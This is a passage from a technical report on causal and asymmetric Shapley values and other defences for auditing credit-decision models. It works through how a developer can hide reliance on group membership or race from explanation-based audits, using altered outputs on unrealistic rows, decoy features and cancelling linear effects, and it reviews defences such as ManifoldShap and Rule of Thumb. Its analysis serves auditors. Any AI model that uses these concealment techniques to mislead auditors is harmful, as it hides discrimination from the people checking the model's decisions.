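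Replacing model A with model B lowers the Shapley value of group membership by 1/2 under the marginal rule and by 1/4 under the causal rule. The difference comes from the coalition with only X1, where the marginal rule runs the model on (1, 0) while the causal rule lets X2 change with X1. Both rules treat the coalition with only X2 the same way.

No attribution method can both give zero to features outside the formula and give equal attributions to models that behave alike. Symmetric causal values do neither. They give X1 an attribution of 1/4 in model B, whose formula does not contain X1, and they explain A and B differently although both models refuse the same people. One can defend the difference on the grounds that if someone outside the group had X2 = 1, model B would refuse her and model A would not. But an auditor has no such cases to check, and the developer can choose how the model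 treats them.

To see how much that choice matters, write a again for the output on (1, 0) and b for the output on (0, 1). The causal attributions for the refused person are

$$\phi_1=\tfrac12-\tfrac{b}{4},\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac{b}{4}$$

The causal attributions depend only on b, whereas her marginal attributions also depended on a. If the outputs are probabilities, b lies between 0 and 1, so φ₁ lies between 1/4 and 1/2. An auditor who only checks whether the attribution is clearly above zero would catch every such model.

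The results are similar when X2 is an imperfect copy of X1. If X2 differs from X1 for one person in a hundred, the causal attributions are (0.5, 0) for model A and (0.245, 0.255) for model B. The row (0, 1) now makes up 0.5% of the population but 50% of our draws for the coalition {2}. This factor of 100 is one divided by the 1% chance that X2 is 1 when X1 is 0, as in the formula above. A developer who changes the model's output for these few people therefore changes the explanations of almost everyone.

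The graph also recovers less of the attribution to group membership as the link between X1 and X2 weakens. If X2 equals X1 with probability q, group membership gets ½(q − ½) under model B. That is 0.2 for q = 0.9 and zero for q = 0.5, where X2 carries no information about the group.

### Direct and indirect effects that cancel

The lower limit of 1/4 holds only because probabilities cannot exceed 1. Many lenders' models produce a score with no such limit, and then b = 2 is enough to make φ₁ zero. Even a simple linear model can do this:

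$$f=2X_2-X_1$$

This model outputs 0 on (0, 0) and 1 on (1, 1), as models A and B do, so all three refuse the same people. It outputs 2 on (0, 1) and −1 on (1, 0). The causal attribution of group membership is zero for everyone in both groups.

The derivation for linear models by Heskes and colleagues explains why. For the chain X1 → X2 and the model β₁x₁ + β₂x₂, the first feature gets

$$\phi_1=\left(\beta_1+\tfrac12\alpha\beta_2\right)(x_1-\bar x_1)$$

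where x̄₁ is the average of X1, and α is how much X2 rises on average when X1 rises by one. The term with β₁ is the direct effect and the other is the indirect effect. Here α = 1, β₁ = −1 and β₂ = 2, so the two cancel. No one has to plan this. Regressions on two nearly identical features often end up with large weights of opposite signs, although an exact cancellation would be a coincidence.

An auditor could ask for the direct and indirect effects separately. For a refused person under this model, they are −1/2 and +1/2, so the auditor would discover the trick. But the developer can also choose a. With a = 1 and b = 2, both effects are zero for everyone the bank refuses. Accepted people then get an attribution of −1/2, which an auditor would notice if they explained acceptances as well as refusals.

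### More features

With two features, only the coalition {2} is open to manipulation, but the share of such coalitions grows quickly with the number of features. If n features have a complete causal order, in which each one affects all later ones, the ancestral coalitions are the empty one, the first feature, the first two, and so on up to all n. That makes n + 1 of the 2ⁿ coalitions, or 11 of 1,024 for ten features. Sparser graphs have more ancestral coalitions. If group membership affects nine features that do not affect each other, 513 of the 1,024 coalitions are ancestral.

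These counts do not translate directly into credit, because coalitions have different weights and an attribution depends on differences between them. An auditor might assume that a sensitive attribute such as race is a root cause that affects every other feature. In that case, race's contribution in an ordering is safe from manipulation only if the coalition it joins is ancestral. Any coalition that contains other features but not race is missing a cause of those features, so race must come first, which happens in one out of every n orderings. In the rest, a developer can alter race's contribution without changing the outputs for real people.

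Suppose group membership causes nine other features, and all ten are always equal. If a model outputs group membership, that feature gets the full 1/2. A model that outputs 1 whenever any of the other nine features is 1 makes the same decisions, but v(S) is 1 for every non-empty coalition S, so each of the ten features gets 0.05, as under the conditional rule.

The graph does better against the kind of attack that Slack and colleagues used, in which the model detects unrealistic rows and switches to a decoy. Consider an idealised version with group membership, eight copies of it that it causes, and an unrelated decoy that is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The model outputs group membership if it agrees with all eight copies, and the decoy otherwise. For a refused person, the attributions are:

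| | Decoy is 1: group | Decoy is 1: decoy | Decoy is 0: group | Decoy is 0: decoy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.08 | −0.20 |
| Causal | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.40 | −0.10 |

The decoy has the largest attribution under the marginal rule, but group membership has the largest under the causal rule. When we set group membership under the causal rule, its copies change to match, so the model has no unrealistic rows to detect. In this example, a developer who expected an audit with marginal values would therefore fail to hide group membership from an audit with causal ones.

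A developer who expects causal values can hide the feature much better, even if the outputs are probabilities. Suppose that group membership is independent of the eight other features, which form four pairs. In each pair, the first feature determines the second exactly, as annual income determines monthly income, and the first takes so many values that two people almost never share one. The model outputs group membership if all four pairs match and the opposite otherwise. The pairs always match for real people, so the bank refuses everyone in group 1 and nobody else. No other feature is a proxy for group membership, so the model has to use group membership itself.

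For a refused person, group membership makes one of two contributions when it joins a coalition:

- If no pair has only its second feature in the coalition, all the pairs match in every row we draw. The average output rises from 1/2 to 1.
- If some pair has only its second feature in the coalition, we draw the first one freely and the two almost never match. The average output falls from 1/2 to 0.

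To find how often each case occurs, give every feature a random arrival time between 0 and 1. If group membership arrives at time t, the chance that a given pair has only its second feature present is t(1 − t). The first case therefore has a probability of

$$\int_0^1\bigl(1-t(1-t)\bigr)^4\,dt\approx 0.506$$

The attribution is 0.506 × ½ − 0.494 × ½, or about 0.006, although group membership fully determines the output. With a fifth pair, the attribution falls to about −0.06. The conditional rule would give the full ½ in both cases.

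Real datasets seldom contain such obvious duplicates, and an auditor could remove them. But weaker dependencies among many features can also let the model detect unrealistic rows. Yeh and colleagues used the same idea when they reversed the influence of sex in regions with little data.

Taufiq and colleagues had already concluded that causal values fail Yeh and colleagues' robustness test, because marginal values fail it and are a special case of causal values. Their argument leaves open whether a graph with arrows between the features might prevent the failure. The examples above show that such a graph does not prevent it, even when the graph is correct.

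### An explanation with no value

*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which causal Shapley values do not exist. An imaginary bank checks the credit of most male applicants but few female applicants, and rejects everyone it has not checked. The features are gender, credit and whether the applicant failed a credit check. The model's output is the approval rate among people with the same three feature values. Nobody with good credit fails a check, so the output is undefined for that combination.

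Bob has bad credit and failed his check. For the coalition that contains only the check, we set the check to failed and draw his credit from the whole population. Half of the draws have good credit, so v(S) is undefined. It is also undefined for the coalition that adds his gender. Every feature's attribution uses both coalitions, so all three attributions are undefined.

Alice, who has bad credit and was turned down without failing a check, gets ordinary numbers. We set her failed check to "no", and plenty of people with good credit have not failed one. The coalition of credit and failed check also causes no trouble for Bob. It lacks gender, which affects who gets checked, but some women do fail checks, so every draw is possible. (Marginal values are undefined for both applicants in this comparison, because Urbaniak and colleagues draw each left-out feature separately.)

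A trained model would hide this problem, because it returns a number for any input. We can work out the consequences from the coalition values that Urbaniak and colleagues publish. Let the model give everyone with good credit and a failed check the same probability of approval. Bob's attributions then depend on this probability as follows:

| Output for the impossible combination | Gender | Credit | Failed check |
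|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.08 | −0.15 | −0.16 |
| 1 | 0.08 | −0.40 | +0.09 |

If the model outputs 0 for an applicant with good credit and a failed check, the failed check counts against Bob about as much as his bad credit. If it outputs 1, the failed check appears to have helped him. Nobody with that combination will ever apply to this bank, so testing the model on applicants could not show which explanation is right.

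### Putting causes first

Asymmetric causal values avoid the problem if the graph is correct and has no hidden common causes. They use only ancestral coalitions, so models with the same outputs for real people get the same attributions. In the running example, group membership gets the full 1/2 for both models, as Frye, Rowat and Feige suggest for a cause that completely determines its effect.

Small changes to decisions about real people also have only small effects on the attributions. The limit for conditional values also applies here, so the average change in an attribution is at most twice the average change in the output for real people. For example, when X1 and X2 differ for one person in a hundred, the asymmetric attributions for a person with X1 = X2 = 1 are (0.5, 0) under model A and (0.49, 0.01) under model B.

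For a root cause that precedes every other feature, the attribution is simple. *Beyond Shapley* (2026), a paper on computing asymmetric values, uses the fact that nothing comes before such a feature in any allowed ordering, which leaves

$$\phi_1=v(\{1\})-v(\emptyset)$$

This is the average output in the applicant's group minus the average output for everyone. If the two groups are equally large, it is half the difference between their refusal rates. A developer can't hide that difference without reducing it. But an auditor can calculate it from a list of decisions, without a causal graph or Shapley values. It is also the same for every member of a group. Like a conditional attribution, it can be large even for a model that uses only income, if race affects income.

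Frye, Rowat and Feige therefore reverse the order when some of these effects are acceptable. They generated two artificial sets of college admissions data, with gender, test score and department as features. In the first, 62% of men and 38% of women got in, only because women applied more often to the competitive department. In the second, the figures were 64% and 36%, and unrecorded referrals also favoured men. They trained a network on each set and used only orderings with department before gender. Gender's average attribution vanished in the first set but not in the second.

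They used the conditional value function, which matters when effects come before their causes. With X2 before X1 in the running example, the causal value function gives (1/2, 0) for model A and (0, 1/2) for model B. These match the marginal rule's values, so the graph makes no difference. The conditional value function gives (0, 1/2) for both models. This resists manipulation, but it also clears model A, which decides by group membership alone, because the auditor has accepted an exact copy of group membership as a legitimate reason.

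## What have experiments on more robust Shapley values shown?

Calculations on small invented models show that a developer can mislead causal Shapley values. No one seems to have published an experiment that involved training a model to mislead causal or asymmetric Shapley values and measuring how well the attack worked. Such an experiment would need data with a known causal graph and an attacker who changes the model's outputs on the unrealistic rows that the graph still produces.

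Researchers have instead tested other defences, including the four below. They used attacks designed for SHAP, LIME or similar methods, and none of them built an attack against the defence they were testing. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about causal values.

### Intervening, then discarding unrealistic rows

The defence closest to causal Shapley values is ManifoldShap, which Taufiq and colleagues proposed. It starts with an intervention, as the causal rule does, but averages only over rows in a region Z of realistic inputs:

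$$v_{\text{man}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\left[f(X)\mid do(X_S=x_S),\,X\in Z\right]=\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[f(X)\,\mathbf 1(X\in Z)\mid do(X_S=x_S)\right]}{P(X\in Z\mid do(X_S=x_S))}$$

The indicator 𝟏(X ∈ Z) is 1 for rows inside the region and 0 for rows outside it. If we set the temperature to 25 °C and no winter day is that warm, ManifoldShap drops the winter rows that the causal rule would keep and averages the model's outputs over the rest.

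In practice, one trains a classifier to recognize realistic rows and replaces the indicator with its output. Alternatively, one can keep drawing rows until the classifier labels a row as realistic.

In the running example, the realistic inputs are (0, 0) and (1, 1). For a person with X1 = X2 = 1, setting either feature to 1 leaves (1, 1) as the only row we can keep, and both models output 1 on it:

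| Model | v(∅) | v({1}) | v({2}) | v({1,2}) | φ₁ | φ₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| B | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

The result is the same whether or not the graph has an arrow from X1 to X2. It is also the same for the model 2X2 − X1, which reduced the causal attribution of group membership to zero.

As under the conditional rule, the price is that X2 gets credit under model A, which ignores it.

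### How large should the region be?

Taufiq and colleagues suggest two ways to define the region. It can contain every point where the data density exceeds a threshold ε, or it can be the smallest region that covers a chosen share of the data, such as 99.9%.

This choice can decide the whole explanation. Suppose again that X1 and X2 differ for one person in a hundred. The smallest region that covers 99% of people contains only the two matching rows, but one that covers 99.9% has to contain all four. Nothing is then left to discard, and ManifoldShap turns into whichever interventional rule it started from. For a person with X1 = X2 = 1, the attributions are:

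| Region and starting rule | Model A (φ₁, φ₂) | Model B (φ₁, φ₂) |
|---|---|---|
| Covers 99%, either rule | (0.25, 0.25) | (0.25, 0.25) |
| Covers 99.9%, marginal rule | (0.5, 0) | (0, 0.5) |
| Covers 99.9%, causal rule with X1 → X2 | (0.5, 0) | (0.245, 0.255) |

So with the wider region and the marginal rule, the original trick works as well as ever.

A region Z can also be too narrow to use, because the definition requires every intervention to have some chance of producing a row inside it. With annual and monthly income, for example, a freely drawn annual figure almost never matches the monthly one we set. We would have to widen Z to include near matches, and a developer can choose the model's outputs for those.

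### What the theorems guarantee

Yeh and colleagues call a value function robust if model changes that are large only where data are scarce have little effect on v(S). Taufiq and colleagues prove that ManifoldShap is robust in this sense when Z contains the points with density above ε. If the difference between two models, multiplied by the density, is at most δ everywhere, then the models differ by at most δ/ε inside Z. ManifoldShap computes v(S) by averaging model outputs over Z, so v(S) also differs by at most δ/ε, which gives a constant T of 1/ε.

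The constant can be very large. For two normally distributed features with a correlation of 0.85 and a region that covers 99.9% of the data, ε is about 0.0003 and T is about 3,300.

They also propose a second definition, which concerns a region instead of a density. A value function is robust on a region Z′ if there is a fixed number T such that

$$\sup_{x\in Z'}|f_1(x)-f_2(x)|\le\delta\quad\text{implies}\quad|v_1(S)-v_2(S)|\le T\delta$$

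for every coalition S. What the models do outside Z′ makes no difference. ManifoldShap satisfies this with T = 1 for any Z′ that contains Z, because it averages only over points where the two models differ by at most δ. Marginal, conditional and causal values all fail if any real cases lie outside Z′, because changes there can shift the average prediction.

This guarantee covers changes outside the region. Inside it, the bound depends on the largest difference between the models, even if that difference affects few people. Models A and B differ by 1 for one person in a hundred, so if the region includes those people, the theorem allows v(S) to change by 1 for everyone. The limit for conditional values depends on the average difference, which would be far smaller here.

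A rule that averages the model's output over some distribution can be robust on Z only if it gives zero weight to points outside Z. Taufiq and colleagues also show that, among the robust rules of this kind, ManifoldShap uses a distribution as close as possible to the interventional one, measured by total variation distance (half the summed absolute difference between two distributions). But any distribution confined to Z is equally close if its density is at least the interventional density throughout Z, so the theorem does not single out ManifoldShap.

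### Tests of ManifoldShap

The main synthetic test used two normally distributed features with a correlation of 0.85, where X1 causes X2 and the true outcome is X1. Taufiq and colleagues compared a model that always outputs X1 with one that adds 5X2 to X1 outside a region meant to cover 99.9% of the data. Both models had zero test error. The table shows how often each method ranked X2 first among 500 data points.

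| Method | Original model | Altered model |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 0% | over 50% |
| ManifoldShap | 4% | about 10% |

The original model does not use X2, so the 4% comes from the restriction to realistic rows. In theory, the alteration should not have affected ManifoldShap, because the two models give the same outputs inside the region. The rise to 10% presumably comes from errors in estimating the region with a variational autoencoder, a neural network that learns to generate data and gives an approximate density.

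This is the closest experiment to a direct test of causal values, because X1 causes X2 in the data. But it is unclear from the paper whether the interventional values accounted for that effect or were marginal. A rough calculation with the exact region suggests they were marginal. Marginal values would rank X2 first for more than four-fifths of the data points, while values that account for the effect would do so for only about a third. If the paper used marginal values, the causal graph would have prevented more than half of the errors here, but nobody seems to have run that comparison.

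For the tests on real data, Taufiq and colleagues adopted the causal structure that Janzing and colleagues use. Under this structure, interventional values are marginal values, and ManifoldShap is a restricted version of the marginal rule.

In the tests on COMPAS and on Communities and Crime, the two decoys correlated with race and misled the conditional estimates. Marginal values also ranked a decoy first more often than race. ManifoldShap ranked race first in most of the 500 cases for each data set and never ranked a decoy first.

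The attack switched to the decoys outside a region that a classifier had learned from randomly altered rows. ManifoldShap apparently used the same region, which makes this result less impressive than it looks, because a real auditor would not know where the developer had drawn the boundary.

The other detail is that the decoys' attributions were exactly zero. On COMPAS, each decoy was 1 for about 90% of African American defendants and for nobody else. With an exact region, a decoy value of 1 would therefore reveal the defendant's race, and the decoy would get credit for that, as X2 does under model A. Zero attribution means the classifier accepted defendants of other races with a decoy value of 1, although no such defendants exist. A developer who knew this could have used those combinations to mislead ManifoldShap.

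Further synthetic tests, also based on the marginal rule, examined the size of the region and the number of features:

- When the correlation between two features reached 0.99, the attributions for the unused feature looked much like the conditional ones.
- In data where X2 closely followed the sine of X1 and the model output X1, the attributions for X2 spread out as the region shrank. Once it covered only 80% of the data, they no longer centred on zero.
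- With 100, 200 or 500 features, all correlated at 0.9, an altered model output X1 on 99.9% of the data and added 10X2 elsewhere. Marginal values ranked X2 first for over 90% of cases. ManifoldShap ranked X1 first for over 80%, and conditional estimates did so for less than half.

The last result is encouraging because a real lender's model may have hundreds of inputs. It also depended little on how precisely the density was estimated. With 50 features, ManifoldShap ranked X1 first in 80% of cases when the autoencoder was trained only briefly, and in 81% with the true density.

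### Multiplying the output by the density

Yeh and colleagues take a different approach in *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations*. They don't discard unrealistic rows but give them little weight. Their Joint Baseline Shapley values compare the applicant x with a single reference case x′, called the baseline, and use

$$v_{\text{joint}}(S)=f(x_S,x'_{\bar S})\;p(x_S,x'_{\bar S})$$

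where p is the density of the data. The left-out features take the baseline's values, so no sampling is necessary. A second version averages over many baselines.

This value function is robust in Yeh and colleagues' sense, with T = 1, because v(S) already includes the density. They also prove that it is the only value function that satisfies a set of axioms, including robustness and a requirement that v(S) depend on the model and the density only at points that share the known values.

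For a person with X1 = X2 = 1 and the baseline (0, 0), the mixed rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) have probability zero, so v is zero for every coalition except the full one, where it is 1 × ½. Both models therefore get attributions of (1/4, 1/4). If X1 and X2 differ for one person in a hundred, the attributions are (0.25, 0.245) for model A and (0.245, 0.25) for model B. This method has no threshold at which it would suddenly revert to the marginal rule.

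Yeh and colleagues tested Joint Baseline Shapley values on the census network they had retrained to reverse the influence of sex where data are scarce. They averaged attributions over 100 people whose sex was coded as 1 and repeated the experiment with five splits of the data. The Joint Baseline attribution for sex fell only slightly, far less than the marginal and conditional ones. They did not include causal values in the comparison.

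The method was also quick to prepare. For photographs from 50 classes of ImageNet, a large image collection, training the classifier that estimates the density took 74 seconds, compared with 2,976 seconds for training a surrogate model for conditional values.

But the attributions describe the product of the output and the density, not the output itself. Suppose group membership is the only feature, 10% of applicants belong to group 1, and a model refuses everyone (an output of 1). For an applicant in group 1, compared with a baseline from group 0, the value function falls from 0.9 to 0.1. Group membership gets an attribution of −0.8 because group 1 is smaller, although the model ignores group membership.

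Taufiq and colleagues give an example of the opposite error, in which the only feature that matters gets nothing. Let two features be independent and normally distributed, and let the model be exp(x₁²/2). Then

$$f(x)\,p(x)=e^{x_1^2/2}\cdot\frac{1}{2\pi}e^{-(x_1^2+x_2^2)/2}=\frac{1}{2\pi}e^{-x_2^2/2}$$

The density cancels the model's dependence on x₁ exactly. The version of Joint Baseline values with many baselines ranked the unused second feature first for all 500 data points. ManifoldShap ranked the first feature higher for over 98% of them. The experiment also compares both methods with marginal values, which strictly speaking do not exist here because the model's average output is infinite. That does not affect the argument against Joint Baseline values.

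The images give a milder indication of the same problem. Yeh and colleagues removed the highest-ranked pixels first and measured how quickly a score fell, so a smaller area under the curve is better. The results are averages over 50 images:

| Method | Output times density | Output alone |
|---|---|---|
| Joint Baseline | 0.207 | 0.549 |
| Single baseline, no density | 0.270 | 0.504 |
| Conditional (surrogate) | 0.348 | 0.556 |

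Joint Baseline values were best at finding the pixels that affect the product of the model's output and the data density. But an auditor wants only the output explained, and the simpler method, which leaves out the density, was better at finding the pixels that affect it.

### Combining SHAP with LIME

In *SHLIME*, Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025) multiply each feature's SHAP value by its LIME value, reasoning that the two methods fail in different circumstances. The attack by Slack and colleagues relies on a detector of unrealistic rows. The F1 score measures the detector's accuracy from 0 to 1, combining the share of unrealistic rows it finds with the share of rows it flags that are in fact unrealistic.

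In a repetition of the COMPAS experiment, the attack on SHAP began to work at an F1 score of about 0.5 and improved gradually. The attack on LIME did little until about 0.75, then improved sharply. The explanation accuracy of the product of SHAP and LIME stayed above 0.8 up to an F1 score of about 0.75, then declined gradually.

Each of these attacks targeted only one of the two methods. When a model recognizes only the rows that SHAP produces, race still has a large LIME value and the decoy a small one, so multiplying the SHAP and LIME values raises race relative to the decoy. A developer who expected the two methods to be combined could train the detector on rows from both. Chauhan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not build such a detector, so they could not compare robustness on equal terms.

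The product also loses the direction of a feature's influence, because two negative values multiply to a positive one. The products no longer add up to the gap between the prediction and the average prediction. The experiment covered one data set and did not include conditional or causal values.

### Explaining only recorded decisions

The strongest published results against the 2020 attack come from a method that never runs the model on an invented row. Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rule of Thumb*, fit a simple model to the decisions that the original model C has already made:

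$$C(x)\approx F\Bigl(G+\sum_{j\in J}g_j(x_j)\Bigr)\quad\text{for every set of features } J$$

G is a constant, and each function g_j gives one feature's contribution, which serves as that feature's attribution. F is the identity for numerical outputs and an S-shaped curve for yes-or-no decisions. Each training step hides a random subset of the features, so that the sum gives a reasonable estimate from whichever features remain. The attributions are not Shapley values, but an auditor can read them in much the same way.

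Rawal and colleagues followed the setup of Slack and colleagues, with the same three data sets and one or two decoys. They tested five models built to mislead SHAP and five built to mislead LIME. For the models built to mislead SHAP, the table shows how often each method ranked the sensitive attribute first.

| Data set | Decoys | SHAP | Rule of Thumb |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 1 | 0% | 100% |
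| COMPAS | 1 | 1.9% | 100% |
| COMPAS | 2 | 35.0% | 100% |
| Communities and Crime | 1 | 4.0% | 90.5% |
| Communities and Crime | 2 | 1.0% | 90.0% |

For the models built to fool LIME, LIME ranked the sensitive attribute first in at most 0.3% of cases, while Rule of Thumb ranked it first in at least 89.5%. Rule of Thumb never ranked a decoy first in any of the ten experiments. It was also faster than SHAP, taking 0.6 seconds for the 618 COMPAS cases with one decoy, compared with 70 seconds for SHAP.

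Rule of Thumb resists these attacks because the model's outputs on unrealistic rows don't affect the explanation, which is also why a surrogate that the auditor trains resists them. An auditor can use the method without access to the model. Rawal and colleagues applied it to product rankings that the news organisation The Markup had collected from Amazon's website. The usual approach is to train a second model to imitate the first and explain the imitation, but SHAP ranked the features differently for imitations of similar accuracy.

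The experiments provide less evidence about false alarms. In COMPAS and Communities and Crime, the decoys were artificial columns with no built-in connection to race, so Rule of Thumb would not be expected to credit them. But it would credit an exact copy of the sensitive attribute. In the running example, with squared error and each feature hidden half of the time, both features get 1/3 under both model A and model B. (The two attributions add up to 2/3, although the gap to explain is 1/2, because the method does not require efficiency.) A lender's model that uses only income could likewise produce a large attribution for race.

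A sum of separate contributions also cannot represent features that matter only in combination. In the earlier example, the model outputs 1 if exactly one of two binary features is 1. Neither feature alone helps predict the output, so both get a contribution of zero. If one of them were group membership, it could change the decision for every applicant without appearing in the explanation, whereas symmetric Shapley values would reveal it.

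Rawal and colleagues compared their method only with SHAP and LIME under these attacks. They mention causal models as a harder problem that their approach avoids. An auditor choosing between recorded decisions and a causal graph therefore has no experiment comparing the two.

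## What goes wrong when the causal graph is wrong or incomplete?

Although recorded decisions can be explained without a causal graph, causal Shapley values need one, and so far we have mostly assumed that it is correct. If the graph is wrong, group membership can get an attribution of zero even if the developer has not changed the model's outputs for impossible applicants.

### The running example under four graphs

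Suppose again that a person has X1 = X2 = 1 and that group membership X1 determines X2, but we mistakenly draw the arrow from X2 to X1. In this graph, setting X1 to 1 no longer changes X2, while setting X2 to 1 also sets X1 to 1. For model A, which outputs X1, v({1}) and v({2}) are then both 1. For model B, which outputs X2, v({1}) is only 1/2. The table gives the attributions (φ₁, φ₂) for this mistake and two others.

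| Graph | Causal: A | Causal: B | Asymmetric causal: A | Asymmetric causal: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 → X2 (correct) | (1/2, 0) | (1/4, 1/4) | (1/2, 0) | (1/2, 0) |
| X2 → X1 | (1/4, 1/4) | (0, 1/2) | (0, 1/2) | (0, 1/2) |
| Hidden common cause | (1/2, 0) | (0, 1/2) | (1/2, 0) | (0, 1/2) |
| Mutual influence | (1/4, 1/4) | (1/4, 1/4) | (1/4, 1/4) | (1/4, 1/4) |

The correct graph gave group membership 1/4 under model B, but reversing the arrow reduces this to zero. A hidden common cause also reduces it to zero, because causal Shapley values then equal marginal ones. If the features influence each other, causal values equal conditional ones.

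The data fit all four graphs. We can write any joint distribution of two features as P(x₁)P(x₂ | x₁) or as P(x₂)P(x₁ | x₂), so an arrow in either direction fits equally well, however many people we observe.

Outside knowledge sometimes rules out a causal graph. For example, an arrow from school to race must be wrong, because a person's school doesn't determine their race. The direction is less clear for disability and unemployment, since each could cause the other. Even without the arrow from school to race, a developer who wants to clear model B can argue that family background determines both race and school, and draw it as a hidden common cause.

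A wrong arrow causes a smaller error when the features are loosely related. If X2 equals X1 with probability q, the correct graph gives group membership an attribution of ½(q − ½) under model B, and the reversed arrow gives it zero. The error is 0.2 for q = 0.9 and 0.05 for q = 0.6.

### Asymmetric values and small mistakes

Asymmetric causal values resist manipulation if the graph is correct and has no hidden common causes, but they are more sensitive than symmetric values to mistakes in the graph. In the table, reversing the arrow lowers the asymmetric attribution to group membership from 1/2 to 0 under both models, even though group membership is the only feature model A uses. The symmetric attribution falls by 1/4.

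An arrow excludes every ordering that contradicts it, however weak it is. That is why an arrow of zero strength changed the asymmetric values in the earlier example by Heskes and colleagues, where a model outputs 1 if exactly one of two binary features is 1.

The same formulas also apply when an arrow is real but weak. Suppose the two features have the same value in 55% of cases instead of 50%, and we explain the output of 0 for a case where both features are 0. Without an arrow, each feature gets −0.225. Adding the arrow X1 → X2 changes the symmetric causal values to (−0.25, −0.20) and the asymmetric ones to (0, −0.45), which is nine times as large a change.

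An arrow of zero strength causes such a jump only if the features interact in the model. If the features are independent and the model adds up their separate contributions, every ordering gives the same attributions.

In *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026), Lee, Liu and colleagues tested how much the graph matters for asymmetric conditional Shapley values on census data. They trained a neural network to predict high income from 12 features and averaged the attributions over 1,000 people. Their first graph was the order that Frye, Rowat and Feige had used, with the four demographic features first. They then asked ChatGPT for a more realistic graph. Its graph had 26 arrows, including one from education to occupation, and no longer required race to come before marital status. Switching to this second graph changed the attributions noticeably.

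Lee and colleagues then altered the second graph in small steps. Adding or deleting a single arrow usually changed the attributions by less than 5% overall. The added arrows were random and included one from marital status to race. Changes to a few critical arrows had larger effects, as did cutting the graph into two halves. They don't think attributions should be completely insensitive to the graph, since a different causal order should lead to a different explanation. They did not test reversed arrows, and averages over many people can hide larger changes in individual explanations.

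In *Causal Integrated Gradients*, Michiels, Ismail and colleagues (2026) tested reversed arrows with a related method. It computes attributions from a model's gradients (its sensitivity to small changes in each feature) and passes credit along a causal graph. These attributions are not Shapley values, but they depend on the graph in a similar way. The researchers simulated gene activity with a known network and corrupted the arrows among the genes that drove the simulation. With the correct graph, the attributions scored 97.8 on how well they recovered those genes.

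| Change to the graph | 25% of arrows | 50% of arrows | 75% of arrows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superfluous arrows added | 96.4 | 95.4 | 93.9 |
| True arrows removed | 93.3 | 89.5 | 70.4 |
| True arrows reversed | 78.6 | 61.8 | 50.7 |

Reversing a quarter of the arrows did more harm than removing half of them. Michiels and colleagues suggest that superfluous arrows are nearly harmless because the data contain no corresponding relationship, so the fitted model gives them almost no weight. Symmetric causal values should also tolerate superfluous arrows, since they too rely on fitted distributions. But an arrow between two features that share a hidden cause can do harm, because the features are correlated and the fitted model will treat that correlation as a causal effect.

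### Common causes that nobody recorded

A causal graph can have every arrow pointing the right way and still be incomplete. In an invented example, a lender's score rises by one point for every 1,000 of income and depends on nothing else. One applicant in ten has a disability, which lowers a person's income by 5,000. Disabled applicants are also older on average, and older people earn more, by just enough that disabled and non-disabled applicants have the same average income. The data do not include age.

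To find v(S) when S contains only disability, we need the average income if everyone were disabled. With the graph disability → income, the software uses the average income of disabled applicants. That equals the average for all applicants, so disability gets an attribution of zero.

If the data included age, we could average over the ages of the whole population. Making everyone disabled would lower the average income by 4,500, because nine-tenths of applicants would each lose 5,000. The score would fall by 4.5 points if disability were added first and would not change if it were added second. The correct attribution for every disabled applicant is therefore the average of the two, −2.25 points.

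In a linear example we can calculate the error directly. Suppose X₂ = cX₁ + dZ plus independent noise, where Z is the hidden cause, all averages are zero, and the expected value of Z given x₁ is kx₁. Then

$$E[X_2\mid do(X_1=x_1)]=c\,x_1,\qquad E[X_2\mid X_1=x_1]=(c+dk)\,x_1$$

We need the first average, but a graph without Z leads us to use the second. For the model βx₂, the first feature's attribution is then ½β(c + dk)x₁ instead of ½βcx₁. Depending on the sign and size of dk, the hidden cause can exaggerate the attribution, cancel it or reverse its sign. More data would not help, because we would still be using the wrong average even if we knew its value exactly.

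Parafita and colleagues criticize conditional Shapley values because these values "cannot block back-door paths", meaning connections through a common cause. Causal Shapley values cannot block these paths either when the common cause is missing from the graph.

If the user includes a hidden cause in the graph, software can check whether the data determine the attributions. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* proves that, for the version based on the real outcome, it is enough to check each feature on its own. Ten features require ten checks instead of 1,024, one per coalition. But the check assumes the graph is correct, so it can't reveal a common cause that nobody has thought of. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of these methods, still lists the effect of confounding on attributions as an open question.

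### Learning the graph from data

With three or more features, the data can reveal the direction of some arrows. For example, suppose smoking and stress are unrelated in the population, but both correlate with coffee drinking. Among people who drink the same amount of coffee, heavier smokers have less stress. This pattern fits arrows from smoking and stress into coffee, but not arrows from coffee into smoking and stress.

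The PC algorithm infers a causal graph from patterns of independence in the data. It first links every pair of variables, then removes the link between any two that are independent once some of the others are known. Finally, it adds arrowheads where it can determine a direction and leaves the other links undirected.

Ng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal SHAP*, use this algorithm so that nobody has to supply a graph. Their method has four steps:

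1. Learn a graph of the features and the real outcome with the PC algorithm.
2. Estimate the strength of each arrow by regression, averaging over the complete graphs that fit the partly directed one. Multiply the strengths along each path from feature i to the outcome and add up the paths, which gives a total effect W_i.
3. Compute contributions as in causal Shapley values, drawing each left-out feature from a normal distribution whose mean depends linearly on its parents.
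4. Multiply each feature's attribution by its share of the total effects, then rescale all attributions so that they add up to the gap between this prediction and the average one.

In symbols, if φ_i is the causal Shapley value from step 3, the final attribution is

$$\phi_i^{\text{final}}=\gamma_i\phi_i\cdot\frac{f(x)-E[f(X)]}{\sum_j\gamma_j\phi_j},\qquad \gamma_i=\frac{|W_i|}{\sum_j|W_j|}$$

Step 3 alone would give a causal Shapley value as Heskes and colleagues define it, except that the distributions are simplified. Step 4 changes it into a different quantity, which still satisfies efficiency but generally not linearity or symmetry.

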